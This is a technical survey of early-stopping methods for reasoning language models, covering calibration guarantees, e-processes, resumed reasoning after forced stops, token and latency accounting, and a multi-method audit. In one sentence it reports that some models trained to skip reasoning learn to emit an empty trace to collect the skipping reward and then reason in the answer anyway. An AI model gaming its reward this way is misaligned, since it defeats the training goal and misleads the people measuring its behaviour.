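- Now: an answer given now would be right.
- End: the answer after full reasoning would be right.
- Later: at least one later trial answer would be right.
- Same: the current answer matches the one after full reasoning.

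A low score for Now and a high one for Later suggest that the model should continue. A high score for Same suggests that it can stop, while a high Now with a low Same suggests that further reasoning may lose a correct answer. The decision is based on a simple weighted sum of these predictions, in which only the weights depend on the penalty for further reasoning. Adding Later and Same to Now and End improved stopping decisions, which supports the argument that current correctness is not enough to decide when to stop.

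On five mathematics benchmarks outside its training data, BELT saved 41% of tokens with Qwen3-1.7B and 51% with OLMo-3-7B-Think, without lowering accuracy. When accuracy was allowed to drop by one point, BELT saved 46.0% of tokens on Qwen3-1.7B and OS-Pruner saved 45.2%. BELT's main advantage is that it takes less computing time to train, about 55 times less than OS-Pruner for five token penalties on the OLMo model.

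A token price is closely related to a token budget. *STARE* (2026), which applies optimal stopping to agents that answer questions about long videos, explains that the price just selects a point on the curve of best possible trade-offs between accuracy and token use. It sets the price so that one percentage point of accuracy is worth 10% of the tokens in an average run.

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) multiplies the reward by a number γ below 1 at each checkpoint, instead of subtracting a penalty for delay. If γ is 0.95, waiting for another checkpoint is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of choosing the same action as full reasoning by at least about 5.3%, for example from 0.60 to 0.632.

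### Teaching a model to propose stopping points

A stopping rule wastes computation if it checks too often and can miss a good place to stop if it checks too rarely. *ESTAR* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to mark possible stopping points, and a separate classifier accepts or rejects each one.

The classifier combines hundreds of small decision trees and uses four kinds of information from the model's output:

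- how strongly the next-token probabilities favour each possible answer
- how that evidence has built up, and how often the leading answer has changed
- whether confidence is rising, and whether the rise is slowing down
- the average and spread of the token probabilities in the trial answer, and the answer's length

ESTAR estimates the chance that stopping now would give the same answer as full reasoning, and stops when this estimate reaches 0.9. Unlike a score for current correctness, the estimate reflects whether further reasoning would change the answer. But the rule has no penalty for token use, so it doesn't weigh a possible change against the extra tokens needed.

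To teach the model to propose stopping points, software forces an answer after each sentence of a reasoning trace and inserts a special stop token where that answer matches the final one, up to five times per trace. The model first learns to reproduce these marked traces. It then trains with GRPO, with rewards for correct answers and for early stop tokens that lead to them.

The table compares ordinary GRPO with the classifier alone and with the full method. USMLE questions come from medical licensing exams, and JAMA questions are difficult clinical cases:

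| Questions | Ordinary GRPO: accuracy, tokens | Classifier alone | Full ESTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE | 78.1%, 2,732 | 76.8%, 549 | 77.1%, 388 |
| JAMA | 57.8%, 2,634 | 56.6%, 419 | 56.1%, 352 |
| MATH500 | 94.0%, 3,962 | 93.2%, 2,019 | 93.8%, 635 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0%, 9,871 | 66.7%, 3,045 | 70.0%, 3,788 |
| Average | 74.9%, 4,799 | 73.3%, 1,508 | 74.2%, 1,290 |

The paper's headline result is a 3.7-fold reduction, from 4,799 tokens to 1,290. Before any GRPO training, Qwen3-8B averaged about 3,730 tokens on the same questions with similar accuracy. Compared with that model, the reduction is 2.9-fold, and the classifier alone achieves most of it.

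The extra training helps most on MATH500, but according to the paper, the data for teaching stop tokens also came from MATH500. Some of that data came from showing the model the correct answer after a failed attempt. The 635-token result on MATH500 may therefore overstate how well the method works on new problems.

The classifier's threshold transferred better than most. At the same threshold of 0.9, accuracy on GPQA, which was not in the training data, fell only from 60.1% to 59.5%, while the average trace shortened from 3,882 tokens to 1,695. Combining many features may make a threshold less sensitive to the task than using one raw score. Still, the method doesn't guarantee how many errors it will cause on a new task.

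### Setting the rule from an error limit

Calibration can provide such a guarantee. The operator of a service first decides how many errors are acceptable, then uses questions with known answers to find a stopping rule that keeps errors within this limit.

Dong and colleagues limit the share of lost questions. A question is lost if full reasoning would answer it correctly but the early answer is wrong. Accuracy can fall by at most this share. In the problem about Allen's age, stopping at 256 tokens loses the question, but stopping at 512 does not.

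They use a statistical method called Learn-then-Test, which works as follows:

1. List the candidate rules from the most cautious to the most aggressive.
2. Run the first rule on n calibration questions and count the lost ones, k.
3. Calculate how likely it would be to lose k questions or fewer if the true rate were exactly at the limit, α.
4. If this probability is at most 5%, certify the rule and test the next one. Stop at the first failure.
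5. Use the certified rule that costs the least.

The probability in step 3 is Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ k], where Bin(n, α) is the number of losses among n questions when each has a chance α of being lost. With a 5% limit and no losses, it is 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 questions, so a smaller calibration set can't certify any rule. With 250 questions, a rule can lose at most six, or 2.4%. This is stricter than the 5% limit because a rule may lose fewer questions in calibration than its true loss rate would predict, just by chance.

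With 95% confidence, every certified rule loses at most 5% of questions, as long as new questions come from the same distribution. Each question counts once, at the point where the rule stops, so the guarantee covers the risk that builds up over many checkpoints. LYNX's calibration left out this risk.

Dong and colleagues apply the same test to two kinds of rule. The simpler one is a fixed token budget for every question. The other, LearnStop, is a logistic regression that combines the confidence and stability of trial answers, the current length and words such as "wait". It predicts whether stopping is safe, which includes cases where full reasoning would be wrong anyway. With a 5% limit and Qwen3-8B, the savings were:

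| Questions | Fixed budget | Best of four single signals | LearnStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1% | 19.8% | 45.7% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 18.7% | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 31.1% | 16.6% | 26.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0% | 2.1% | 11.0% |

Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the fixed budget saved 20.5% on average and LearnStop saved 22.7%. The single signals, such as confidence, entropy and agreement, saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very strict threshold to meet a 5% limit, so it stops few traces. Many papers compare their methods only with full reasoning, so a simple cut-off might achieve some of the savings they report.

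LearnStop's advantage over a fixed budget varied widely. With Qwen3-32B, it saved 17.0 points more on GSM8K but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro. The models got 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning. Stopping early can't turn a correct answer into a wrong one on those questions, so a fixed budget can cut all their long traces short without using up any of the error limit.

The better choice also depends on the limit and on how the service charges for trial answers. In 8 of the 15 combinations, the better choice changed at least once as the limit rose from 5% to 20%. Frequent checks soon become too expensive if the service charges for sending the whole prefix again with every trial answer. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the Qwen3 models, LearnStop lost its advantage when a re-sent token cost 2.6% to 7.9% as much as a generated one. When re-sent tokens were free, certifying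 both kinds of rule and using the cheaper one raised the average saving to 23.7%.

The guarantee often failed when the rules were used on a different task. Dong and colleagues took rules certified on one benchmark and applied them unchanged to another, in 44 pairings. Both the fixed budget and LearnStop exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of them, with worst losses of 50.8% and 45.0%. Most failures came from moving to a task with longer traces. For example, when the rules for Qwen3-8B were moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, the fixed budget lost 22.6% of questions and LearnStop lost 21.6%. Rules moved to a task with shorter traces usually stayed within the limit but saved much less than they could have.

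Recalibrating on the new task brought average losses back below 5% in all 44 pairings, but the operator has to notice the problem first. Ordinary traffic doesn't show which questions the model got wrong because it stopped early, since the model never finishes those traces. To measure the losses, the operator must let the model finish reasoning on a sample of questions with known answers.

### Deciding when to give up

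Dong and colleagues consider only rules that return an answer. A system can also stop because the question looks too hard, and then decline to answer or pass the question to a person or another model. *Conformal Thinking* adds this option with two thresholds. The system stops and answers when confidence reaches the upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls to the lower one.

A constant lower threshold would miss a trace whose confidence stays at a mediocre level, so this one rises with length:

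λ₋ = l + (u − l) / (1 + e^(−c(ω − sB)))

Here ω is the number of tokens written, B is the maximum, l and u are the lowest and highest values of the threshold, c controls how steeply it rises, and s sets the midpoint of the rise. With B = 10,000, l = 0, u = 0.9, c = 0.001 and s = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.04 at 2,000 tokens, 0.45 at 5,000 and 0.86 at 8,000. A trace whose confidence stays at 0.3 would end after about 4,300 tokens.

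Calibration sets limits on two errors. The first is stopping confidently with a wrong answer. Unlike a lost question, this counts even if full reasoning would also have been wrong. The second is giving up when the current or later trial answers would have been right. The method adds a correction to each measured error rate before comparing it with the limit, to allow for a small calibration set. If several rules pass, it chooses the most efficient one. The signal this rule uses may change with the limit.

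Wang, Suresh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on AIME, using 50 calibration questions and 40 random splits. With the correction, error rates stayed below the chosen limit, which many splits exceeded without it.

The lower threshold was most useful when many questions were unsolvable. When at least half were unsolvable, confidence in many traces never reached the upper threshold, and adding the lower threshold saved tokens at similar accuracy. When solvable questions outnumbered unsolvable ones three to one, the upper threshold provided most of the saving.

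Error rates also stayed within the limit when the researchers calibrated on either AIME or GPQA-Diamond and tested on the other. This looks more encouraging than Dong and colleagues' 18 failures, but the test used only one model and measured a different kind of error. Calibrating on short traces and testing on long ones caused problems, particularly for the lower threshold, whose shape depends on length. The guarantee also assumes that error rates change steadily as the thresholds move, which is hard to verify with a small sample.

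Some questions have no answer because they leave out necessary information. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) detect such questions from the wording of the trace. They compared traces for complete arithmetic problems with traces for the same problems with some information removed, and collected 102 expressions such as "impossible to determine". These expressions are more specific than "hmm" or "wait".

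One of their rules measures the density of these expressions (the number per token) every 250 tokens. It records the highest density measured in each calibration trace. With 99 calibration traces and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these maxima. Because the rule uses each trace's maximum, the 5% limit applies to the whole trace, however many checks it contains.

Calibration needs only well-posed questions, so nobody has to guess how users might phrase unanswerable ones. The rule also works with models that show only their text. But its 5% limit applies only to the chance of halting on a well-posed question, and it depends on new well-posed questions resembling those used for calibration. The limit doesn't guarantee that the rule will catch any particular share of unanswerable questions.

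An answer can be doubtful when a hard token limit forces the model to finish. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), the model answers within the limit, and a separate calibrated rule then uses the answer's token probabilities to decide whether to submit or withhold it. The calibration controls how often the system submits a wrong answer.

### Treating evidence as a betting account

In October 2026, Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, proposed a rule that needs no calibration questions. It works like a betting account that starts with 1 unit of money. At each step, the rule bets part of the account that the signal will be above its recent trend. The account grows if the signal is above the trend and shrinks if it is below. After t steps, it contains

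Eₜ = (1 + b₁φ₁)(1 + b₂φ₂) … (1 + bₜφₜ)

where bᵢ is the share of the account bet at step i and φᵢ is the evidence, between −1 and 1. If the bet is 0.5 and the evidence is 0.3 at every step, the account grows by 15% each time. It contains 18.8 after 21 steps and passes 20 after 22. In the actual method, the bet starts at zero and increases as evidence builds up, with a maximum of 0.5, so reaching 20 would take 23 steps.

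The number 20 is 1/α, where α = 0.05 is the limit on the chance of a false alarm. If the signal doesn't tend to be above its trend, the bets make no profit on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the account ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so the rule can check after every step and still stay within the limit. An account with this property is called an e-process. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) had already used one to decide when a language model had generated enough text.

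Lee, Han and Kim keep two running totals of evidence. The first is evidence for stopping with an answer, measured by how far the signal is above its slow-moving average. The second is evidence for giving up, and it grows when the signal falls. Whichever total reaches its limit first determines whether the model stops with an answer or gives up.

The guarantee applies to the signal, not to whether the answer is right. A wrong answer that keeps repeating can make the signal rise and lead to a stop. With α at 0.1, 25.6% of all traces stopped on a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one. With α at 0.01, 13.5% still did.

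Even the guarantee about the signal applies only when the signal has no upward trend, and trial answers usually become more stable as reasoning progresses. The paper gives a weaker bound for this case, α times a constant c. Its measured values of c for the first account range from 158 to 1,118, so at α = 0.1 the bound is at least 15.8, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

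The same α also produced different error rates across models and tasks. With α set to 0.1, the share of traces that lost a correct answer ranged from 16.0% to 40.8%. So although the software still runs without recalibration, an operator can't infer the error rate from α.

The comparison with *Conformal Thinking* covers three models and four mathematics benchmarks, where full reasoning averaged 72.6%. The table shows the accuracy of the e-process, using answer stability as its signal, and of the best of three signals for *Conformal Thinking*, which had 50 calibration questions:

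| Tokens used, as a share of full reasoning | E-process, can give up | *Conformal Thinking*, can give up | E-process, always answers | *Conformal Thinking*, always answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30% | 44.1% | 35.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| At most 50% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| At most 70% | 65.6% | 48.6% | 63.7% | 63.1% |
| At most 90% | 69.0% | 64.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |

The e-process did much better than *Conformal Thinking* when both methods could give up, but at most about two points better when they always had to answer. One likely reason for the larger gap is that 50 questions are too few to calibrate *Conformal Thinking*'s lower threshold well. The e-process also did better when *Conformal Thinking* used thresholds calibrated on a different model or task.

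Accuracy stayed well below that of full reasoning at most token budgets, partly because taking a trial answer after every paragraph added between 45% and 85% to the tokens in a full trace. The choice of signal also matters, because confidence and EAT tend to level off once the reasoning is going well. A level signal provides almost no new evidence, so evidence accumulated too slowly.

Lee, Han and Kim recommend adding a calibration step for applications that need a strict limit on wrong answers. This step again requires questions with known answers.

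## What happens after a forced stop and how much is saved

Every stopping rule described so far assumes that a model will start its final answer once software inserts the end-of-thinking token. But the model can keep reasoning in the space meant for the answer. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens and how much extra computation it uses.

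### When the model resumes its reasoning

They used DEER and Dynasor to stop four models on five sets of mathematics and science questions. They then counted how often the model later wrote a second end-of-thinking token of its own, which suggests that it had still been reasoning:

| Model | Stopped by DEER | Stopped by Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
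| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

The two 14-billion-parameter models differ widely, so size alone can't explain the results, and training probably matters too.

The text between the two end-of-thinking tokens looks like ordinary reasoning. When DEER stopped the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME, the affected answers had a median of 4,674 tokens and 22 uses of "Wait" before the second token, compared with 463 tokens and no uses of "Wait" after it. The model never wrote a second end-of-thinking token when it had ended the trace on its own. On MATH-500, it wrote one in about 40% of cases when the stop had removed more than nine-tenths of the trace, but rarely when the stop had removed less than a fifth. The length of the resumed text correlated at 0.67 with the amount of reasoning removed. Apparently, the model was still doing some of the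 reasoning that the stop was meant to save.

A model can also resume reasoning in its final answer without writing a second token. Nguyen and colleagues searched final answers for reopened traces and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually". They found these signs after nearly half of the early stops with Qwen3.5-4B, but almost never with gpt-oss-20b. A word search also picks up some uses of "actually" that have nothing to do with resumed reasoning. Stopping later did not always reduce the rate, which rose again for Qwen3.5-4B towards the end of the trace. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) describes the same problem in models trained to skip their reasoning on easy questions. Some learn to begin with an empty trace, which earns the reward for skipping, and then reason in the answer.

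Koh and colleagues suspected that the model pays too little attention to the inserted token. A model's attention weights come from a score s for each earlier token. The experiment added a constant to the score of the inserted token throughout the answer:

s′ = s + α

This multiplies the token's weight relative to all the others by e^α. With α = 4, the factor is about 55, so a token that had 0.1% of the attention would have about 5%.

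With DEER and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, boosting the inserted end-of-thinking token reduced the share of traces in which the model resumed reasoning from 16.3% to 3.8%, and the average answer length from 1,252 tokens to 667. Boosting the token just before it made the problem worse, and boosting two other positions gave no clear benefit, so the effect depends on the end-of-thinking token itself.

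Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%, but it fell on many of the questions where the model had originally resumed its reasoning. It dropped from 91.9% to 79.8% on 99 such questions from MATH-500, and from 84.1% to 68.2% on 44 from GSM8K. The resumed reasoning had been making up for stops that came too soon. Preventing the model from resuming saves more tokens but removes this protection against a bad stopping rule.

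The same kind of boost, with α = 2, had less effect on QwQ-32B. Its rate under DEER fell only from 33.9% to 28.0%, and accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The model wrote a second token in 60.3% of cases even when forced to skip reasoning entirely, so the pattern may come from training.

Some simpler fixes worked about as well on the DeepSeek model. With a phrase announcing the answer inserted before the end-of-thinking token, only 0.1% of traces resumed reasoning, and accuracy was 74.6%. Inserting the token twice reduced the share that resumed to 4.4%. Forbidding the model to write a second end-of-thinking token backfired, because the model kept reasoning anyway. Its answers grew to 2,189 tokens and accuracy fell to 69.4%.

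### What a saving has to count

Resumed reasoning moves tokens from the trace to the answer, so a method that reports only the length of the trace will overstate its saving. Nguyen and colleagues count four parts:

total cost = reasoning + trial answers + other text used for checking + final answer

The averages that Koh and colleagues report for DEER show how much the final answer alone can matter. The last two columns here follow from their token counts:

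| Model | Reasoning tokens | Final-answer tokens | Saving in reasoning | Saving in both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 5,510 → 3,743 | 822 → 917 | 32% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5,635 → 4,157 | 769 → 1,059 | 26% | 19% |
| QwQ-32B | 4,868 → 2,707 | 636 → 2,282 | 44% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4,156 → 3,262 | 547 → 1,252 | 22% | 4% |

QwQ-32B has the largest saving in reasoning, but most of it disappears once the answer is included.

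Trial answers also add to the token count. Mo and colleagues point out that the original papers on DEER and Dynasor left discarded trial answers out of their token counts. In their own test of DEER, including trial answers only lowered the saving from 30.3% to 28.2%. In other tests, trial answers added far more tokens. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* counted every generated token and found that DEER made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B use 30.7% more tokens than full reasoning on average, and over four times as many on GPQA-Diamond. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Dynasor used about three times as many tokens as full reasoning on programming tasks.

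Resumed reasoning may explain part of this too. When the Nemotron model was told to skip its reasoning on MATH-500, it used more than twice as many tokens as it did with full reasoning. A model like that could easily respond to a request for a short trial answer with another long piece of reasoning, unless the software caps the answer's length.

The remaining overhead comes from rereading the prefix for each trial answer. Mo and colleagues calculate that, without a cache, regular checks would make the model reread between 11 and 53 times as many tokens as it writes in full reasoning. DEER checks less often, so it would reread about 4 times as many. They also cite a stopping rule from Dong and colleagues that, compared with full reasoning, uses 32% fewer tokens with a cache but 121% more without one.

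### Why fewer tokens may not save as much time

When a model writes a single sequence, the hardware must read all of the model's weights from memory for every token. *You Only Think Once* (2026) notes that this takes longer than the arithmetic. In its tests, Qwen3.5-9B took 18.5 milliseconds per token and 343.8 seconds per problem, which implies about 18,600 tokens per problem. The paper's own method, running on a 4-billion-parameter model, generated more tokens (26,100) in less time (182.5 seconds). Part of the difference in time is due to the smaller model, but the comparison shows that token counts can be a poor predictor of waiting time.

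Speculative decoding gets more out of each reading of the weights. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one run and keeps the ones it accepts. SpecExit, the method that Yang, Bai and colleagues developed at Tencent, takes its stopping signal from the same draft model. If h is a hidden state, the draft model's last step normally multiplies it by a matrix to score the possible next tokens. SpecExit adds three more outputs:

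Wh = [token scores, confidence, progress, remaining length]

Progress runs from 0 to 1, and remaining length is the number of reasoning tokens still needed. The training labels come from inserting the end-of-thinking token after each paragraph of a finished trace and finding the earliest place where the model still gives its original answer. During generation, SpecExit smooths each signal by adding a tenth of the new reading to nine-tenths of the previous average. The main version stops at a paragraph break when confidence is above 0.8, progress is above 0.3 and the predicted remaining length is below 200 tokens. The draft model has to run anyway, so the signal requires no trial answers.

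Yang, Bai and colleagues measured both tokens and total running time. The table shows changes relative to full reasoning with Qwen3-4B-Thinking:

| Questions | DEER: tokens, time | Speculative decoding alone | SpecExit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −32%, +48% | 0%, −10% | −54%, −51% |
| MATH500 | −27%, −2% | −1%, −25% | −29%, −31% |
| AIME | −9%, −10% | +1%, −23% | −9%, −15% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0%, +55% | −1%, −35% | −22%, −58% |

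DEER generated a third fewer tokens on GSM8K but took one and a half times as long, because it interrupted generation to produce trial answers. SpecExit avoided this delay. Its accuracy was within 1.5 points of full reasoning on GSM8K and at least as high on the other three sets. However, much of its speed comes from speculative decoding. On MATH500, it was only 7% faster than speculative decoding alone, despite generating 28% fewer tokens, and on AIME it was 10% slower. One possible reason is that the running time for a small set of questions depends heavily on the slowest one, which may not have stopped early.

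The paper's summary reports an average reduction of 66% in length and a speedup of up to 2.5 times over speculative decoding. These figures match the paper's result for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on GSM8K. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the average reduction works out to about 44%.

Methods whose checks need little computation do save time as well as tokens. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, PUMA ran 1.40 times as fast as full reasoning with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.28 times as fast with a 14-billion-parameter one, while DEER was slower than full reasoning on both. *SABER* reports that average response time fell by 37.8% and 43.7% on two models. Dong and colleagues found that response time fell in proportion to the number of tokens when the serving software could reuse its cache. So the extra delay comes mostly from how a method makes its checks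 and how the software handles them.

### Ten methods on the same traces

Developers usually choose their own models, thresholds and ways of counting when they test their methods. A November 2026 audit in Nguyen and colleagues' survey compares ten methods using the same test. It covers five models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output) and eight benchmarks with 10,832 questions in total. Five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and academic subjects, one covers programming, and two (TruthfulQA and HaluEval) test whether models repeat or accept false statements.

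Each model first wrote a full trace for every question, up to 32,768 tokens, and software replayed the same trace for every method. So the methods' results could differ only because of where they stopped and chance in the final answers.

For comparison, a hindsight oracle tried 12 token budgets between 512 and 32,768 on each question and took the smallest one that gave a correct answer.

The audit's efficiency score is called TITE, for target-integrated token efficiency. It asks how many tokens a method needs to reach a given level of accuracy, compared with the oracle. Let a₀ be the accuracy without reasoning and aₕ the oracle's accuracy. The targets are spread evenly between them:

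a(q) = a₀ + q(aₕ − a₀), for q = 0.001, 0.002, …, 1

For each target, C(q) is the lowest cost limit at which correct answers within that limit make up the required share of all questions. The score is the average of

e(q) = min(1, C_oracle(q) / C_method(q))

over the 1,000 targets, with e(q) = 0 for any target that the method never reaches.

Suppose a model answers 4 of 10 questions correctly without reasoning and the oracle gets 8 right. The targets then require 5, 6, 7 or 8 correct answers, in equal shares. With these (invented) costs, the method scores (0.50 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/4, or 0.25:

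| Correct answers required | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle's cost limit, in tokens | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Method's cost limit, in tokens | 1,200 | 3,200 | 4,000 | never reached |
| Efficiency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The results for gpt-oss-20b give a good idea of the whole. Each cell shows accuracy, followed by TITE where it applies. The programming test leaves out three methods because they need complete trial answers, which would be whole programs:

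| Method | Mathematics and science | Programming | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 38.1% | 38.5% | 53.6% |
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 51.0% | 61.1% |
| Hindsight oracle | 89.4% | 62.4% | 70.3% |
| Density of uncertain expressions | 82.4%, 0.191 | 51.4%, 0.038 | 60.9%, 0.060 |
| PUMA | 79.9%, 0.278 | – | 60.5%, 0.110 |
| DEER | 77.3%, 0.381 | 52.8%, 0.074 | 59.4%, 0.095 |
| EntroCut (entropy) | 77.3%, 0.380 | 47.8%, 0.098 | 59.5%, 0.096 |
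| Ten matching answers | 74.1%, 0.289 | – | 60.9%, 0.084 |
| Dynasor | 70.9%, 0.286 | – | 61.0%, 0.068 |
| Asking the model if it has reasoned enough | 70.4%, 0.281 | 46.4%, 0.141 | 60.0%, 0.086 |
| Thought calibration (probe) | 66.1%, 0.216 | 45.8%, 0.104 | 60.2%, 0.119 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1%, 0.254 | 42.4%, 0.073 | 59.3%, 0.101 |
| TERMINATOR (probe) | 45.0%, 0.089 | 41.0%, 0.051 | 54.9%, 0.036 |

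In mathematics and science, the only method that kept full accuracy saved few tokens, and the others lost 2.5 to 37 accuracy points. No method was best everywhere. The highest score for each model in this group ranged from 0.207 to 0.406. In programming, four of the five models had no score above 0.15.

Factual questions gave the weakest results. Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 45.9% with EntroCut, but 52.4% with no reasoning and far fewer tokens. Full reasoning raised its score only to 56.9%, so there was little accuracy to gain.

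The highest TITE in the audit was 0.468, for thought calibration on programming tasks with Gemma 4 E4B, but accuracy was 38.7%, compared with 41.5% after full reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues also had DEER and EntroCut vote on when to stop. This gave the best TITE in mathematics and science with Gemma, 0.406, but accuracy fell from 60.4% to 45.8%. A method can therefore get a high TITE by answering the easier questions with little reasoning while getting many of the others wrong, so an operator who cares about accuracy needs to check it alongside TITE.

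### Correct answers that do not last

In their audit, Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often a correct answer was lost later in the same trace. Whenever a method stopped on a correct answer, they checked the answers that other methods got from later points. The share of wrong answers among these ranged from 0.83% (gpt-oss-20b on AIME) to 20.59% (the 8-billion-parameter model on HaluEval). In programming, the range was 8% to 18%.

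These figures include chance. HaluEval questions have only two possible answers, so a model that is guessing will often be right once and wrong the next time. To separate real losses from chance, Nguyen and colleagues stopped a sample of traces at random points and had the model answer eight times at each one. For a trace with K stopping points, they averaged the drops in accuracy over all pairs of points:

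A = [2 / (K(K − 1))] Σ max(pₐ − p_b, 0), for every pair with a before b

If a model gets 6, 4 and then 7 answers right out of 8, accuracy drops only between the first two counts, by 0.25, so A is 0.25/3, or about 0.083. But with only eight answers, a drop from 6 to 4 can easily happen by luck. The audit therefore simulated traces in which the true accuracy never falls and subtracted the average A found there. The remainder was 1.17 percentage points on average and 3.56 for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, so there are real losses, but they are much smaller than one would infer from the 20.59% figure.

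A close reading of 40 traces, drafted by an AI model and checked by people, shows two ways in which correct answers are lost. Sometimes the reasoning changes. In one TruthfulQA question, the model first judged options A and B to be correct, then thought of an exception for trade secrets and kept only B. In other cases, the forced answer changes while the written reasoning still supports the same answer, which accounted for 23 of the 56 changes between right and wrong in unstable traces. Most methods, though, failed mainly because they stopped before the model had worked out the answer.

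### Whether the remaining reasoning supports the answer

A trace that stops early may give the right answer without showing why it is right, which matters if someone will read the reasoning. In a test of four methods on four models and four benchmarks, another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, rated from 10 to 100 how well the remaining text justified the answer. For correct answers, the average rating was lower than for full reasoning in 63 of the 64 comparisons.

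Except for TERMINATOR, which lost as much as 73 points, the losses were mostly 4 to 17 points in programming and 10 to 32 on TruthfulQA. Some loss is almost unavoidable, since removing text can remove steps of the argument. Full reasoning had the same weaknesses. Among its badly rated responses, 36% had an incomplete derivation and 49% had reasoning that contradicted the final answer.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* reports a more favourable result for PUMA, which was not part of this test. Its judge gave PUMA's shortened traces an average score of 54.3, compared with 44.1 for full traces. But that average includes conciseness, which rose from 15.7 to 40.2. Completeness fell slightly, from 67.6 to 64.8, and justification rose from 51.8 to 54.8. PUMA may preserve arguments better than other methods because it stops only once the reasoning becomes repetitive, but the two papers used different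 judges and questions.

### How far to trust the audit

Like the hindsight oracles described earlier, the audit's oracle can benefit from luck. It succeeds on a question if any of 12 budgets produces a correct answer. Someone who guessed independently at random among four options 12 times would include the correct one with probability

1 − (3/4)¹² = 0.968

or 97% of the time. The real effect is smaller. The 12 answers share much of their reasoning, and any budget longer than the trace gives the model nothing new to work with. On factual questions the oracle reached only 61% to 74%, far from 97%. On AIME, blind guessing would hardly help. But the oracle also gets up to 12 attempts at each program, and some of its 11-point gain in programming with gpt-oss-20b may come from the extra attempts and not from better stopping points. Drawing a fresh answer at the chosen budget would show how much.

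An inflated oracle lowers every method's TITE. In programming with gpt-oss-20b, accuracy was 38.5% without reasoning, 51.0% with full reasoning and 62.4% for the oracle. A method that matched full reasoning would achieve only (51.0 − 38.5)/(62.4 − 38.5), or 52%, of the oracle's gain over no reasoning, so it could not score above 0.52 even if it used no more tokens than the oracle. With Gemma the limit is 0.83, because its oracle was only 2.8 points above full reasoning. This helps explain why the highest score, 0.468, comes from Gemma. The low scores are therefore partly due to how the audit defines the best possible outcome, but the accuracy losses in the table do not depend on the oracle.

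Some of those losses may come from how the audit set up the methods. It retrained TERMINATOR and thought calibration only on mathematics problems. With the 8-billion-parameter model, TERMINATOR scored 28.6% in mathematics and science, barely above the 26.9% for no reasoning, which suggests the retrained probe failed on this model. For PUMA, the audit lowered the confidence threshold from 0.98 to 0.90 and allowed confidence to fall by 0.05 instead of 0.03, so the audited version stopped more readily than the original. In programming, DEER judged confidence from at most the first 100 tokens of a program, which often contain little more than standard opening lines.

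All five models are also small, with at most about 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger commercial models.

### Why the methods' own results look better

Accuracy fell much further in the audit than in the developers' tests:

| Method | Change in accuracy in the developers' tests | Change in the audit, mathematics and science |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | 0.3% to 5.0% higher | 3.1 to 11.6 points lower |
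| PUMA | about the same on average | 2.5 to 15.1 points lower |
| CoDE-Stop | 1.5 to 5.2 points lower | 3.3 to 27.0 points lower |
| Dynasor | no loss | 7.0 to 28.3 points lower |
| Thought calibration | little effect on familiar questions | 11.1 to 49.4 points lower |

All five methods did worst with Qwen3.5-4B, the model that most often resumed its reasoning after a stop. The audit cut off final answers at 2,048 tokens, so some of these responses may have hit that limit before reaching an answer. If so, the stop itself caused part of the loss, and one of the fixes that Koh and colleagues tested might recover it. Resumed reasoning can't explain all the losses, since CoDE-Stop also lost 22 points with gpt-oss-20b, which hardly ever resumed.

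Thresholds probably explain more. The audit used one setting per method for all models, whereas developers often choose settings that suit the models and questions in their tests. With its default setting, Dynasor lost 56 to 70 points in Mo and colleagues' tests on competition mathematics while saving 77% to 90% of tokens. The audit's version waited for more agreement among trial answers and lost less. Dynasor's developers had tested it on easier problems, where trial answers settle sooner.

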